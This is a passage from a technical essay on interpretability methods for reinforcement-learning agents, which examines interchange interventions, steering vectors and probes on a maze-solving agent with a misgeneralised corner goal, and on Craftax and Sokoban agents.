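Mini and colleagues infer from the success of these predictions that the agent has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. The regression is consistent with that account, but also with an agent whose only goal is the cheese. Such an agent might get worse at detecting cheese in unfamiliar places and fall back on a habit of heading up and right, which could produce the same three negative coefficients. In some mazes the agent goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. In one, it settles in a dead end below the corner. According to the blog post, the researchers at first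 treated such cases as exceptions, but later decided that "get cheese" and "go to the top right" together don't fully describe the agent's goals.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Internal tests could add to these behavioural results. Mini and colleagues focused on a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. When they moved the cheese around a maze, the positive activations in eleven channels moved with it.

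This way of finding the channels avoids a problem with the coin direction in CoinRun, which might respond only to a coin beside a wall. The researchers put the cheese in many places, including some far from the corner, so they could see that the channels follow the cheese itself.

They tested whether the network uses this information with what amounts to an interchange intervention. They ran the network on a base maze but replaced the activations of the eleven channels with those from a source maze. If the channels affect behaviour only by conveying where the cheese is, a source maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, even if its walls are very different. A source maze with cheese elsewhere should make the agent behave as if the cheese were there.

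Across 200 mazes, the agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the source maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the position of the cheese affects what the agent does in mazes where the cheese and the corner lie in different directions. A network that only ever headed for the corner would not need this information.

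The 11% counts against the hypothesis in its strict form, which predicts no changes at all when the cheese stays in the same place. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also affect behaviour weakly through something other than the cheese. A second measurement makes that other influence look larger. For 30 mazes, they averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square, and repeated the swap with eleven randomly chosen channels as a control:

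| Channels swapped | Cheese in same place | Cheese in random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position matters only for the cheese-tracking channels, as the hypothesis predicts. But swapping those channels still has about 70% of its effect when the cheese stays in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the output, and that the average hides whether the changes are small and scattered or concentrated on a few important squares. The second point is a good one, since the two goals differ in the choice made at the decision square. The 40% and 11% figures are therefore more useful, although the paper reports no random-channel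 control for them.

### Why 40% is not an interchange intervention accuracy

The 40% that Mini and colleagues report is how often the swap changed the action, regardless of what it changed to. It is not an IIA for the high-level model "go to the cheese", which would count how often the action after the swap was a step towards the source's cheese position.

Moving the cheese often shouldn't change the action. Suppose the cheese is up one passage from the decision square, the corner is along another to the right, and the agent normally goes up. If the source's cheese is further along the upper passage, the correct move is still up. The action should change only if the new position lies along a different passage. Some swaps may have no correct answer, because the cheese's position in the source is inside a wall in the base maze.

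The rate of change does put limits on the IIA. Let $c$ be the share of swaps after which the network's action changes, and let $q$ be the share for which the high-level model predicts an action different from the network's original one. Then

$$\max(0,\ 1-q-c)\ \le\ \mathrm{IIA}\ \le\ 1-|q-c|$$

The IIA reaches its upper limit when as many changes as possible happen in the right places and in the right direction, and its lower limit when as many as possible are wrong. With $c = 0.40$ and a model that also predicts a change in 40% of swaps, the IIA could be anything from 20% to 100%. If the model predicts a change in 60% of swaps, the range is 0% to 80%. Mini and colleagues do not report $q$, so the same 40% could come from a network that follows the cheese perfectly or from one that usually turns the wrong way.

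Another worry is that the swap both removes the signal for the cheese's real position and adds one for a new position. Suppose the agent was going up towards the cheese and, after the swap, turns right, towards the corner. It may be heading for the new position, or it may have lost track of the cheese and gone back to heading for the corner. Either case would count towards the 40%.

The illustrated examples in the paper's appendix don't resolve this. In each one, the researchers installed a cheese position at either the top right or the bottom right. With the top-right position, both explanations predict a move towards the top right. With the bottom-right position, the agent usually went to the top right anyway. To separate the explanations, a researcher would need to score swaps that put the cheese along a passage leading to neither its real position nor the corner. Even then, we shouldn't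 expect a perfect score for "go to the cheese", because this agent sometimes prefers the corner even to real cheese.

### Moving the target by hand

Another of Mini and colleagues' experiments gives better evidence that the agent can head for a new position. They set just one activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value (+5.5), instead of copying activations from a second maze. The activation was in channel 55, one of the eleven, at the place in the 16×16 grid that matched a spot they had chosen in the maze. The agent often went towards that spot and ignored the cheese, though this did not work everywhere.

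To measure the effect, they removed the cheese from the mazes and calculated a "normalised path probability" for each target square. If the direct path to the square takes $t$ steps, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent takes the correct action at step $i$, then

$$P_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

This is the geometric mean of the step probabilities, which makes near and distant squares comparable. In 13×13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 over all open squares after the edit to channel 55, and 0.695 when the researchers edited all eleven channels, using a smaller value (+1.0) in each.

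These numbers are averages of per-step probabilities, not success rates. An agent that took the correct action with probability 0.647 at each of ten steps would follow the whole direct path only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% of the time if the probability were 0.695. The true chance of arriving is higher, because an agent can pause or take a wrong turn and still get there, and because the averages combine squares that the agent reaches easily with squares that it hardly ever reaches.

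The edits worked best for squares near the path from the start to the top-right corner, but they raised the path probability at every distance from that path. A return to the agent's habit of going to the corner can't explain this. In the comments under the blog post, a co-author guessed, without calculating it, that editing about eleven activations would draw the agent to the top left about 50% of the time but to the bottom right only about 14%.

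Putting real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find. Hilton and colleagues' buzzsaw edit in CoinRun also removed only part of the network's response to buzzsaws. The hand-made edits may also poorly imitate cheese's effect on these channels, which would weaken them even if the network had no other mechanism. The difference between real cheese and the edits is therefore evidence for other mechanisms, but it doesn't measure how much they contribute.

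The eleven channels also do not all have the same effect. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 affected the agent only in certain parts of the maze. An alignment map that assigned all eleven to a single variable, "position of the cheese", would hide this difference. A commenter on the post asked whether channel 55 is part of a motivation or only encodes a belief about where the cheese is.

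### Vectors that work in one direction

Mini and colleagues also tried to change the strength of each goal. They ran the network on a maze with cheese, and again on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the starting square both times. The difference between the two sets of activations in the middle layer is the "cheese vector". They then added a multiple of it to the activations at every later step:

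$$A' = A + \alpha\, v_{\text{cheese}}, \qquad v_{\text{cheese}} = A_{\text{with cheese}} - A_{\text{without cheese}}$$

Setting $\alpha = -1$ subtracts the vector. At the starting square, this trivially reproduces the activations for a maze without cheese. The effect elsewhere in the maze is less predictable, because the activations there are different. In a test on 100 mazes, the subtraction greatly reduced the probability that the agent would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. According to the blog post, random numbers of a similar size made the agent's behaviour incoherent instead. But adding the cheese vector ($\alpha = +1$) did not strengthen the agent's tendency to go to the cheese.

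A "top-right vector" gave the opposite pattern. The researchers built it by comparing the original maze with a version in which the mouse could reach a point higher up at the top right. Adding the vector made the agent more likely to go to the top-right corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. Turner, who supervised the project and found this vector, wrote that he did not know why. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector both draws the agent to the corner and makes it ignore the cheese.

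The results fit better with the idea that the cheese vector controls whether the network registers cheese at a particular spot than with the idea that it controls how much the agent wants cheese. If it controlled wanting, adding and subtracting it should have opposite effects. If it controls whether cheese is registered, subtracting it hides the cheese, while adding it gives the network no new information. This explanation is also supported by the finding that the vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. In several mazes, subtracting the vector changed behaviour exactly as removing the cheese did, though in a few it did not. The pattern also varies between networks. In the network trained with a 6×6 region, adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in the one maze that Turner describes.

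The top-right vector is harder to interpret. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a priority for going to the corner and that adding the vector raises it. But if the agent's usual preference for the corner depended on the same activations, subtracting the vector should weaken that preference. The experiment shows how to strengthen the preference but doesn't show what normally produces it.

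### Signals for up and right

Later work on the same network examined the last convolutional layer, which is closer to the output. Some channels in that layer act as direction signals. The agent nearly always goes up when channel 121 is strongly active and right when channel 73 is.

When the cheese is in its training region, these signals point to the cheese. At decision squares where channel 73 was strongly active, the cheese was to the right 98% of the time. When the cheese was outside the region, it was to the right at only about a third of such squares, and the corner was to the right at the rest. The agent still went right 98% of the time. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because decision squares in the training-style mazes tend to be closer to the cheese.

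In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is seldom useful, setting one of these channels, channel 121, to zero raised the share of mazes in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%. So part of the misgeneralisation passes through a channel whose effect on the later layers makes the agent more likely to go up, even when the cheese is somewhere else.

This is the same problem for causal abstraction as CoinRun, on a smaller scale. If a researcher used only training mazes to test whether channel 73 stands for "the cheese is to the right", the channel would seem to fit that description almost perfectly. In the new mazes, the later layers respond to the channel just as before, but it no longer reliably indicates where the cheese is. The eleven channels in the middle layer, however, keep following the cheese when it leaves the training region. Somewhere between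 the middle layer and channel 73's layer, the position of the cheese loses much of its influence over the direction of travel, and a swap in the middle layer can't show where or why.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked for an explanation with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In one maze, the map showed high activity near the cheese while the agent moved away from it, towards the top right. They wondered whether the corner was a subgoal, a place the agent visits on its way to the cheese. If so, an agent already in the corner should head for the cheese. When they put it there, it gave the moves towards the cheese a combined probability of less than 10%, compared with about 51% for moving down.

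That was a fair test of the subgoal idea, and the result counted against it, but the test used only one maze. Another of Trim and Grayston's examples separates "go up" from "go towards the corner". In a maze where the agent could go up, or go left along a route that brought it closer to its target, it went left with 96% probability. So the agent has learned more than a preference for particular directions, even though some late channels look like simple direction signals. They also built interactive tools for grouping activations into recognisable concepts. These worked well on the first layer, where they picked out corners, walls, the mouse and the cheese. In the layer that contains channel 55, the groups no longer had a clear meaning.

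### A goal that depends on where the cheese is

In causal abstraction, the goal of reaching the cheese requires a variable $G$ whose value is the position of the cheese and which determines the agent's next step. Mini and colleagues have good evidence that the network represents that position and that changing the representation changes the agent's route. This holds outside the training region, so the network has learned more about cheese than it would need to go to the corner. But the position of the cheese only partly determines the route, and in many mazes the agent goes elsewhere even though the cheese is visible.

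A better high-level model would let $G$ switch between the position of the cheese, $C$, and that of the corner, $K$. The model could set $G = C$ when the cheese is close enough to both the agent and the corner, and $G = K$ otherwise. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) starts from a related hypothesis, that cheese affects a maze-solving agent's decisions only when the agent is within a certain area around it.

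Swaps could test such a model's predictions. If the agent ignores distant cheese in a base maze, installing a cheese position close to the corner but off the agent's path should make it detour to that position. Installing a distant position in a base maze where the agent goes for the cheese should make it go to the corner instead. Mini and colleagues show examples that fit this pattern, but they did not score the predictions over a large set of swaps. A researcher would also have to fix the switching rule before running the swaps. Otherwise, the researcher could explain any trip to the corner by saying that the cheese must have been too far away.

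Even a high score would support only a rule about cheese and corners, with thresholds estimated from one kind of maze. That is a narrower claim than "the agent pursues cheese". The regression behind the rule mispredicts more than one run in six, although some of those errors are unavoidable because the agent chooses its actions partly at random.

The corner is harder to test than the cheese because it is always in the same place in mazes of the same size, and swaps can't reveal a target that never moves. Using mazes of different sizes avoids this problem. When Turner took a top-right vector from a small maze and added it in a larger one, the agent went to the middle of the larger maze. The vector may encode the place in the image where the small maze's corner had been. If so, the network has a variable for the corner's position, and swaps between small and large mazes could show whether that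 variable controls the agent when no vector is added.

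## What a partial score says about an agent with competing motivations

The maze network sometimes goes to the corner instead of to real cheese, so its IIA for "go to the cheese" would probably fall between chance and 100%. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) discusses how to interpret a score like 70%, which could mean that the high-level model is mostly right or that it is a completely misleading account of the network.

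### Where the scale starts and ends

A score of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing the scores that a useless map and a perfect map would get. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) had to work out both in *Interpretability at Scale*, when they applied causal abstraction to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave Alpaca two prices and an amount, and told it to say yes only if the amount lay between the prices. It answered correctly 85% of the time.

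They compared four high-level models, all of which always give the right answer. One has a variable for whether the amount is above the lower price, and another has variables for both comparisons. The "midpoint" model calculates the point halfway between the prices and checks how far the amount is from it. The "bracket" model stores the two prices together as one interval. To find the alignment maps, Wu and colleagues used Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. They report the best of three runs:

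| High-level model | Untrained, random rotation | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Lower price only | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Both prices | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Midpoint | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

The bracket model's score of 0.72 is weaker support than it looks, because a random rotation scores 0.60. The gain is less than half the gap between 0.60 and Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85. Both boundary models close the whole gap from their baseline and slightly exceed 0.85, which can happen when a swap moves the network into a better state than the one it was in. Wu and colleagues accept the boundary models and reject the other two.

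Alpaca's mistakes don't explain every failed swap. When Wu and colleagues used only inputs that Alpaca had answered correctly, the model with both prices still scored 0.88.

Task accuracy is a sensible ceiling for Alpaca, because there is no reason to think that its wrong answers served some other goal. With an agent, whether the failures served another goal is the question in dispute. The maze network reached the cheese in 71.4% of its runs. If a researcher used that figure as the ceiling, an IIA of 70% would count as 98% of the maximum, and the score would no longer reflect the trips to the corner, which are the evidence for a proxy goal.

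### Three agents that score 70%

Suppose a researcher tests three hypothetical agents at decision squares with three ways forward, one to the source's cheese position, one to the corner and one to the base's own cheese. The researcher swaps in the source's cheese position, so "go to the cheese" predicts a move towards that position. "Go to the corner" always predicts a different move, so every pair is a discriminating pair. In 700 of 1,000 swaps, the new cheese position is near the corner, and in the other 300 it is far from it.

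- The **switcher** goes to the cheese when it is near the corner, and otherwise goes to the corner.
- The **weigher** responds to both targets in every maze. It chooses the cheese with probability 0.7 and the corner with probability 0.3, wherever the cheese is.
- The **seeker** always goes to the cheese, but the alignment map covers only part of its representation of where the cheese is. The rest still encodes the base's cheese, and in 30% of swaps that remainder determines the move.

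All three agents score about 70%, but their failures differ:

| Agent | Correct, near the corner | Correct, far from the corner | Where it goes when the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switcher | 700 of 700 | 0 of 300 | Corner |
| Weigher | 490 of 700 | 210 of 300 | Corner |
| Seeker | 490 of 700 | 210 of 300 | Base's cheese |

Splitting the score by distance identifies the switcher, and looking at where the agent goes after a failed prediction identifies the seeker. The researcher needs both checks because the weigher matches the seeker on the first and the switcher on the second.

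The switcher's score is the share of swaps that put the cheese near the corner. If the researcher had used 950 such swaps out of 1,000, the same switcher would have scored 95%. The weigher and the seeker would still have scored about 70%.

Real agents would be harder to classify. A weigher's response to the cheese might weaken with distance, so it too would score better when the cheese is near the corner. To tell it from a switcher, the researcher would have to plot the score against distance and see whether it falls gradually or drops suddenly. The regression on the maze network can't separate the two by itself, since logistic regression fits a smooth curve to either kind of agent.

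The seeker might also go to the corner out of habit when a partial swap makes the two cheese positions in its activations cancel out. The researcher can check by putting real cheese at the source's position, with no swap. The seeker will go to it every time, the weigher 70% of the time, and the switcher only if the cheese is near the corner. If an agent reliably goes to real cheese but not to a swapped-in position, the alignment map is probably at fault. Some of the maze network's failures would probably have this cause, since real cheese attracted it more strongly than any edit did.

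### What failed swaps look like in real networks

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used a similar design in *Mixing Mechanisms* to study how language models answer questions about a list of pairs. In the base input of their example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source input, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

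After the swap, each possible answer indicates a different mechanism. If the network looks up its answer by position, it will output "jam", because the source's question is about the second pair. If it looks up the name Ann, it will output "ale". If it holds a direct pointer to the source's answer, it will output "pie". If the swap has no effect, it will output "tea".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found all three mechanisms in use. In a small Gemma model with lists of 20 groups, position alone controlled the answer at the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Some answers matched none of the three predictions, and these tended to come from places near the one the positional mechanism predicted. So the positional mechanism was still active there but imprecise, which a failure rate alone would not have shown.

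Their final high-level model combines the three mechanisms and predicts a probability for each possible next word. Its probabilities agree 95% with the network's. The weigher also needs a model that predicts probabilities. A model that assigns 0.7 to the cheese and 0.3 to the corner describes it exactly, but one that predicts a single move can't be expected to score above 70%, however good the alignment map.

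In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), Li, Tan and colleagues look for the groups of inputs on which a hypothesis works. They draw a graph with a point for each input and connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. They search for groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. This relaxes the approach in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which looked for the largest group with no failures. Pîslar and colleagues consider that earlier approach too rigid, because a single failed swap counts as total failure.

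Li and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 small to evaluate "(A and B) or C", with each of A, B and C true half the time. They deliberately started with a crude hypothesis, that one place in the network held the final answer. This hypothesis scored 0.78. The graph split the inputs into those where "A and B" was false and those where it was true. The place they had tested seemed to hold only C, which equals the final answer whenever "A and B" is false.

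A short calculation shows why the wrong hypothesis did so well. Suppose that the swap replaces only C. If C is true in the source, the network says True, as the hypothesis predicts. That covers half of the swaps. If C is false in the source, the prediction is right only when "A and B" has the same value in the base and the source. The expected score is then

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\Big[\big(\tfrac34\big)^2 + \big(\tfrac14\big)^2\Big] = 0.81$$

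which is close to the 0.78 that Li and colleagues measured. A score of about 80% can therefore come from a variable that only coincides with the hypothesised one on most inputs, much as a proxy goal coincides with the intended goal.

All the failures in this calculation come from swaps between the two groups. If we split the swaps by the base input alone, the scores would be 88% and 63%, and the hypothesis would look roughly right in both groups. A researcher testing a maze agent should therefore split the score by both the base and the source input.

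A high score within a group can also be uninformative. In another experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether part of a Llama model represented the main language of a city. The overall score was only 14.3%, but groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities scored about 98%. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change anything, so a high score there is weak evidence that the network represents language in the hypothesised way.

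### A variable for the active goal

The switcher fails 30% of the time on "go to the cheese" because the high-level model leaves out its rule for choosing a target. We can simplify the switching model suggested for the maze network, in which $G$ is either the cheese's position $C$ or the corner's position $K$, and give the choice its own variable $S$. With $r$ for a threshold distance,

$$S = [\,\mathrm{dist}(C, K) \le r\,], \qquad G = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } S \text{ is True} \\ K & \text{if } S \text{ is False} \end{cases}$$

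and the agent steps towards $G$ as before. If the network really has a variable like $S$, a researcher should be able to swap it without moving the cheese. The source then determines which kind of target the agent pursues, and the base determines where that target is.

Swapping $C$ has different effects, because the network uses the new position to work out $S$ again. The model predicts these destinations:

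| Cheese in base | Cheese in source | No swap | Swap $C$ | Swap $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the corner | Far from it | Base's cheese | Corner | Corner |
| Far from the corner | Near it | Corner | Source's cheese position | Base's cheese |

In the top row, both swaps send the agent to the corner, so a success there doesn't show which variable the researcher has found. The bottom row distinguishes them, because swapping $S$ there should make the agent head for distant cheese that it would normally ignore. A researcher who tested only the top row could mistake a representation of the cheese's position for a switch between goals.

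The table assumes that the network computes $S$ after the layer where the swap happens. If it has already computed $S$ by then, swapping $C$ in the top row should send the agent to the source's distant cheese position, and in the bottom row the agent should still go to the corner.

For the seeker, $S$ would always be True, so swapping it should have no effect. The weigher has no switch to swap either, because its preference is the same in every maze.

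### Switches that can fit anything

Suppose the high-level model has a switch that selects the source's cheese, the corner or the base's cheese at each three-way fork, and the researcher sets it after seeing where the agent went. The model will score 100% on any agent that takes one of the three passages, including one that chooses at random.

A rule will do much worse if the researcher has to fix it in advance and test it on new mazes. On average, any such rule will match only a third of the choices of an agent that chooses evenly at random. The best rule for the weigher will score about 70%. For the switcher, a rule based on distance should score close to 100%, except in mazes where the cheese is near the threshold.

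Pîslar and colleagues built combined models of this kind for GPT-2 small. They trained the network to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs, and used DAS to test what each layer represented. They could still find the separate numbers up to layer 4, but by layer 11 they could find only the total. In the layers between, models such as "the first two numbers have been added" had intermediate scores.

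The combined model assigns each input to one of several simple models. Any inputs that fit none of them go to a "trivial" model, which specifies only that the network computes the total. The trivial model scores 100% at every layer because it specifies no intermediate steps. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both faithfulness, which is the IIA, and strength, which is the share of inputs that a non-trivial model explains. A greedy algorithm groups the inputs. It ranks them by how many of their swaps succeed, then adds them to a group as long as the group's average IIA stays above a chosen level.

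Requiring higher faithfulness usually leaves fewer inputs explained. In a second task, Pîslar and colleagues studied the evaluation of short logical expressions, with 64 possible inputs. When they required an IIA of 100%, the single models in one comparison covered half of the inputs or fewer, while the combination covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%. When they lowered the requirement to 80%, every model, single or combined, covered all of the inputs.

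These results show that combined models can describe more of what the network did, but they don't test whether the switching rule is right. Pîslar and colleagues grouped the inputs according to which swaps succeeded, then scored the groups on the same inputs, counting only swaps within a group. If 70% of inputs are in one group and 30% in the other, then 42% of random pairs have one input from each group and go unscored. For a maze agent, the unscored pairs would include the swaps in the bottom row of the table, which are the best test of $S$.

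Both tasks are small enough to list every input, so predicting which group a new input belongs to matters less than it would for an agent. Li and colleagues go further by training classifiers to make that prediction for unseen inputs. On a task much like the one Gur-Arieh and colleagues used, swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24% of pairs. A simple rule picked out questions about the first three groups or the last group in a list of ten, and the positional hypothesis scored 90% on those. A classifier that used the network's internal features picked out inputs on which the hypothesis scored 98%. But researchers who use internal features to predict where a hypothesis works may not learn why it works there.

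Those unseen inputs were of the same kind as the ones used to find the groups. For an agent, the researcher should also hold back contexts that differ in some important way. In a 13×13 maze, "the cheese is within six squares of the corner in each direction" and "the cheese is in the top-right quarter" pick out nearly the same places, so a researcher who tests only a random sample of new 13×13 mazes can hardly tell the two rules apart. In a 25×25 maze, cheese ten squares from the corner can satisfy the second rule but not the first.

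Some studies have tested maps or models in changed contexts. Wu and colleagues learned an alignment map with prices of $5.49 and $8.49, then tested it with $2.51 and $5.51. The score was 0.94 with the original prices and 0.95 with the new ones. It fell to 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the question or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". The combined model of Gur-Arieh and colleagues also performed well on much longer inputs with other text between the groups.

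### Whether any threshold could confirm a goal

A researcher who uses an IIA threshold, such as 90%, to confirm that an agent has the intended goal risks setting it too low. In the results on logical expressions, every candidate explained every input at a threshold of 80%.

Even with a higher threshold, whether a model passes depends on the choice of swaps. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version scored 98.4% when each variable had a 10% chance of being swapped and 55.9% when the chance was 50%, so it would pass a 90% threshold only on the first test.

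The choice of threshold can also change a comparison between networks. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a standard language model with one trained to withstand adversarial inputs. It measures how many internal connections are needed to reproduce each model's behaviour on a task. The two models need the same number of connections at 85% faithfulness, but the standard one needs many more to get close to 100%.

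A more basic problem is that an average can hide rare failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined three published "circuits", small parts of a network that are supposed to perform a task by themselves. They replaced the activations outside each circuit with activations from another input and measured how far the output diverged from the whole network's. On a task where GPT-2 small had to identify who received an object, the average divergence across a million pairs of inputs was 5.15, and the largest was 14.64, more than five standard deviations above the average.

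Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. The test sentences used only eight objects, so the test may have missed other failures. Another circuit, which completes a phrase such as "from the year 1743 to 17" with a later year, did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the whole network's.

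Asiaee also tested circuits on the task with the objects and found that they recovered 96% to 97% of the network's normal behaviour on average. The two studies use different measures, so their numbers don't contradict each other. But a researcher who saw only the average would have no reason to test a necklace.

Perfect results leave some risk too. If 3,000 independent swaps produce no failures, the researcher can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1% for swaps of that kind. An agent with an independent 0.1% chance of failing at each decision has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 decisions.

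Failures that cluster in one context are harder to find. Suppose an agent always pursues the wrong goal in a context that makes up one in 10,000 of the test swaps. Its interchange intervention accuracy could be 99.99%, and the researcher would need about 30,000 random swaps for a 95% chance of including that context even once. If the researcher suspects the context, a few dozen swaps from it would be enough to reveal the failure.

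Asiaee describes a way to look for failures without distorting the average. The researcher samples suspicious swaps more often, then gives them less weight when calculating the score. In the experiments, this was more useful for finding failures than for confirming a high score. In one case, establishing that the IIA was above 90% took 131 swaps with this method instead of 64.

A threshold would be more informative if it applied to the lowest score among the contexts that the researcher tests separately. The switcher passes a 90% threshold on the average score if the cheese is far from the corner in at most 10% of the swaps. It fails the same threshold on the lowest score, because it scores zero in those mazes.

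## Whether the swapped variable is a goal, a plan or a belief

A variable can control an agent's behaviour in every context that a researcher tests and still not be the agent's goal. A reader asked whether channel 55 in the maze network encodes only a belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that the team counts changing where the agent thinks the cheese is as changing its cheese-seeking motivation. On this view, a motivation is whatever part of the network pulls the agent towards a target that tracks the cheese, and it has to consist of simpler parts that don't look like motivations. The reader agreed about the simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent, whose actions would depend on its beliefs in complicated ways.

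Their disagreement is partly about words, but the difference between a goal, a plan and a belief matters for predicting behaviour. An agent that avoids cheese needs to know where the cheese is just as much as one that seeks it.

### Why a location swap fits every reading

A goal is the outcome the agent steers towards, and a plan is a series of moves for getting there. I use "belief" to mean only information about how things are that the rest of the network uses.

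Suppose an agent always heads for the cheese, so its goal variable $G$ always equals the cheese's position $C$. The researcher can swap $C$, from which the network recomputes $G$, or swap $G$ directly. In both cases, the agent in base maze $b$ takes the step $\mathrm{step}(L_b, C_s)$ towards the source's cheese position, where $L_b$ is now the layout of the base maze. The swap can't show which variable the researcher has found, for the same reason that swaps on ordinary CoinRun levels can't separate the coin from the end of the level.

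To separate belief from goal, we need an agent that sometimes has a reason not to go to the cheese. Imagine one trained to fetch the cheese in mazes with a green border, and to leave by an exit in mazes with a red border. The source maze is green. The researcher swaps a variable from it into three different base mazes:

| What the variable holds | Green base, same walls | Green base, different walls | Red base, same walls |
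|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: where the cheese is | Source's cheese position | Source's cheese position, by a new route | Exit |
| Goal: where to go | Source's cheese position | Source's cheese position, by a new route | Source's cheese position |
| Plan: which moves to make | Source's cheese position | Source's moves, even into walls | Source's cheese position |

The goal, plan and belief readings all predict the same result in the first column. Changing the walls distinguishes the plan reading from the other two, and changing whether cheese is worth having distinguishes the belief reading from the goal reading.

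In the real maze network, channel 55 is unlikely to represent a plan, because editing it often drew the agent to the chosen spot whatever the layout of the maze's walls. The evidence favours a belief over a goal, because the eleven channels follow the cheese even into places where the agent tends to ignore it. This is not decisive, because the channels might also stay active at the cheese if the agent wanted it but wanted the corner more. The red-border test can't be used here, since this network never trained in mazes where it had to leave the cheese alone. A researcher could train another network that way, but it might represent cheese differently.

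### A Craftax agent with no goal to steer

An agent whose current goal varies should be easier to study, because a researcher can look for activations that vary with the goal. In Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, the agent earns rewards for increasingly complex achievements and has to gather resources, make tools and fight monsters along the way.

One researcher trained a transformer with about 5 million parameters on the game Craftax for a billion steps, then looked for its goals with linear probes, which are simple classifiers used to predict some property from a network's activations. The researcher tried to predict the agent's next achievement, item or interaction, which would be subgoals in the game as a whole.

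The probes were accurate, but so were baseline probes that received only the agent's observation. The observation includes the agent's inventory, which often makes clear what the agent should do next. The researcher then added the probes' directions to the activations as steering vectors to try to make the agent pursue something else, but this didn't work.

The researcher concluded that the agent doesn't seem to represent explicit goals. The tie with the baseline is weak evidence for that, because if the next achievement follows from the observation, a probe on the observation will predict it whether or not the agent represents it. The failed steering is better evidence, although it covers only the directions the probes found.

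Changing the weights worked better. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent on other rewards, such as a reward for killing cows, then transplanted some of the changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned copy on the new task. Each set of weights worked for its own task, and the researcher found no common set that could be changed to redirect the agent to any goal. The results looked more like reflexes tied to particular goals than like long-term reasoning with a replaceable goal.

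The transplanted weights had also just learned the new task, so the original agent may not have stored a weaker version of that goal in the same place. The experiment shows that a small change can redirect the agent, but not that the agent has a goal variable. A high-level model with such a variable might well fail a swap test on this agent even though it plays competently.

### Plans inside Sokoban networks

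Researchers have found much clearer internal variables in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, and most of these variables are plans. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them back, so one bad push can make a level impossible to finish.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, on 8×8 levels with four boxes. The network is "model-free", meaning that its designers did not build in a model of how the game works. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

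Bush and colleagues used probes to look for the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either answer can also be "never". Unlike the Craftax probes, these did far better than baselines that received the raw observation. When Bush and colleagues drew the answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When they made the agent wait before its first move, the arrows predicted its later actions better.

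They then tested whether the arrows affect behaviour. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way round, and another 200 in which it could push the last box along a short or a long route. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. Bush and colleagues added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route:

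| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on the agent's route. In layer 3 their average success rate was 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five sets of vectors. Success rates can't be negative, so at least one set must have succeeded more than 60% of the time. With only two routes, disrupting the short one might be enough to make the agent take the other. The result for the box's route in layer 3 is more convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there.

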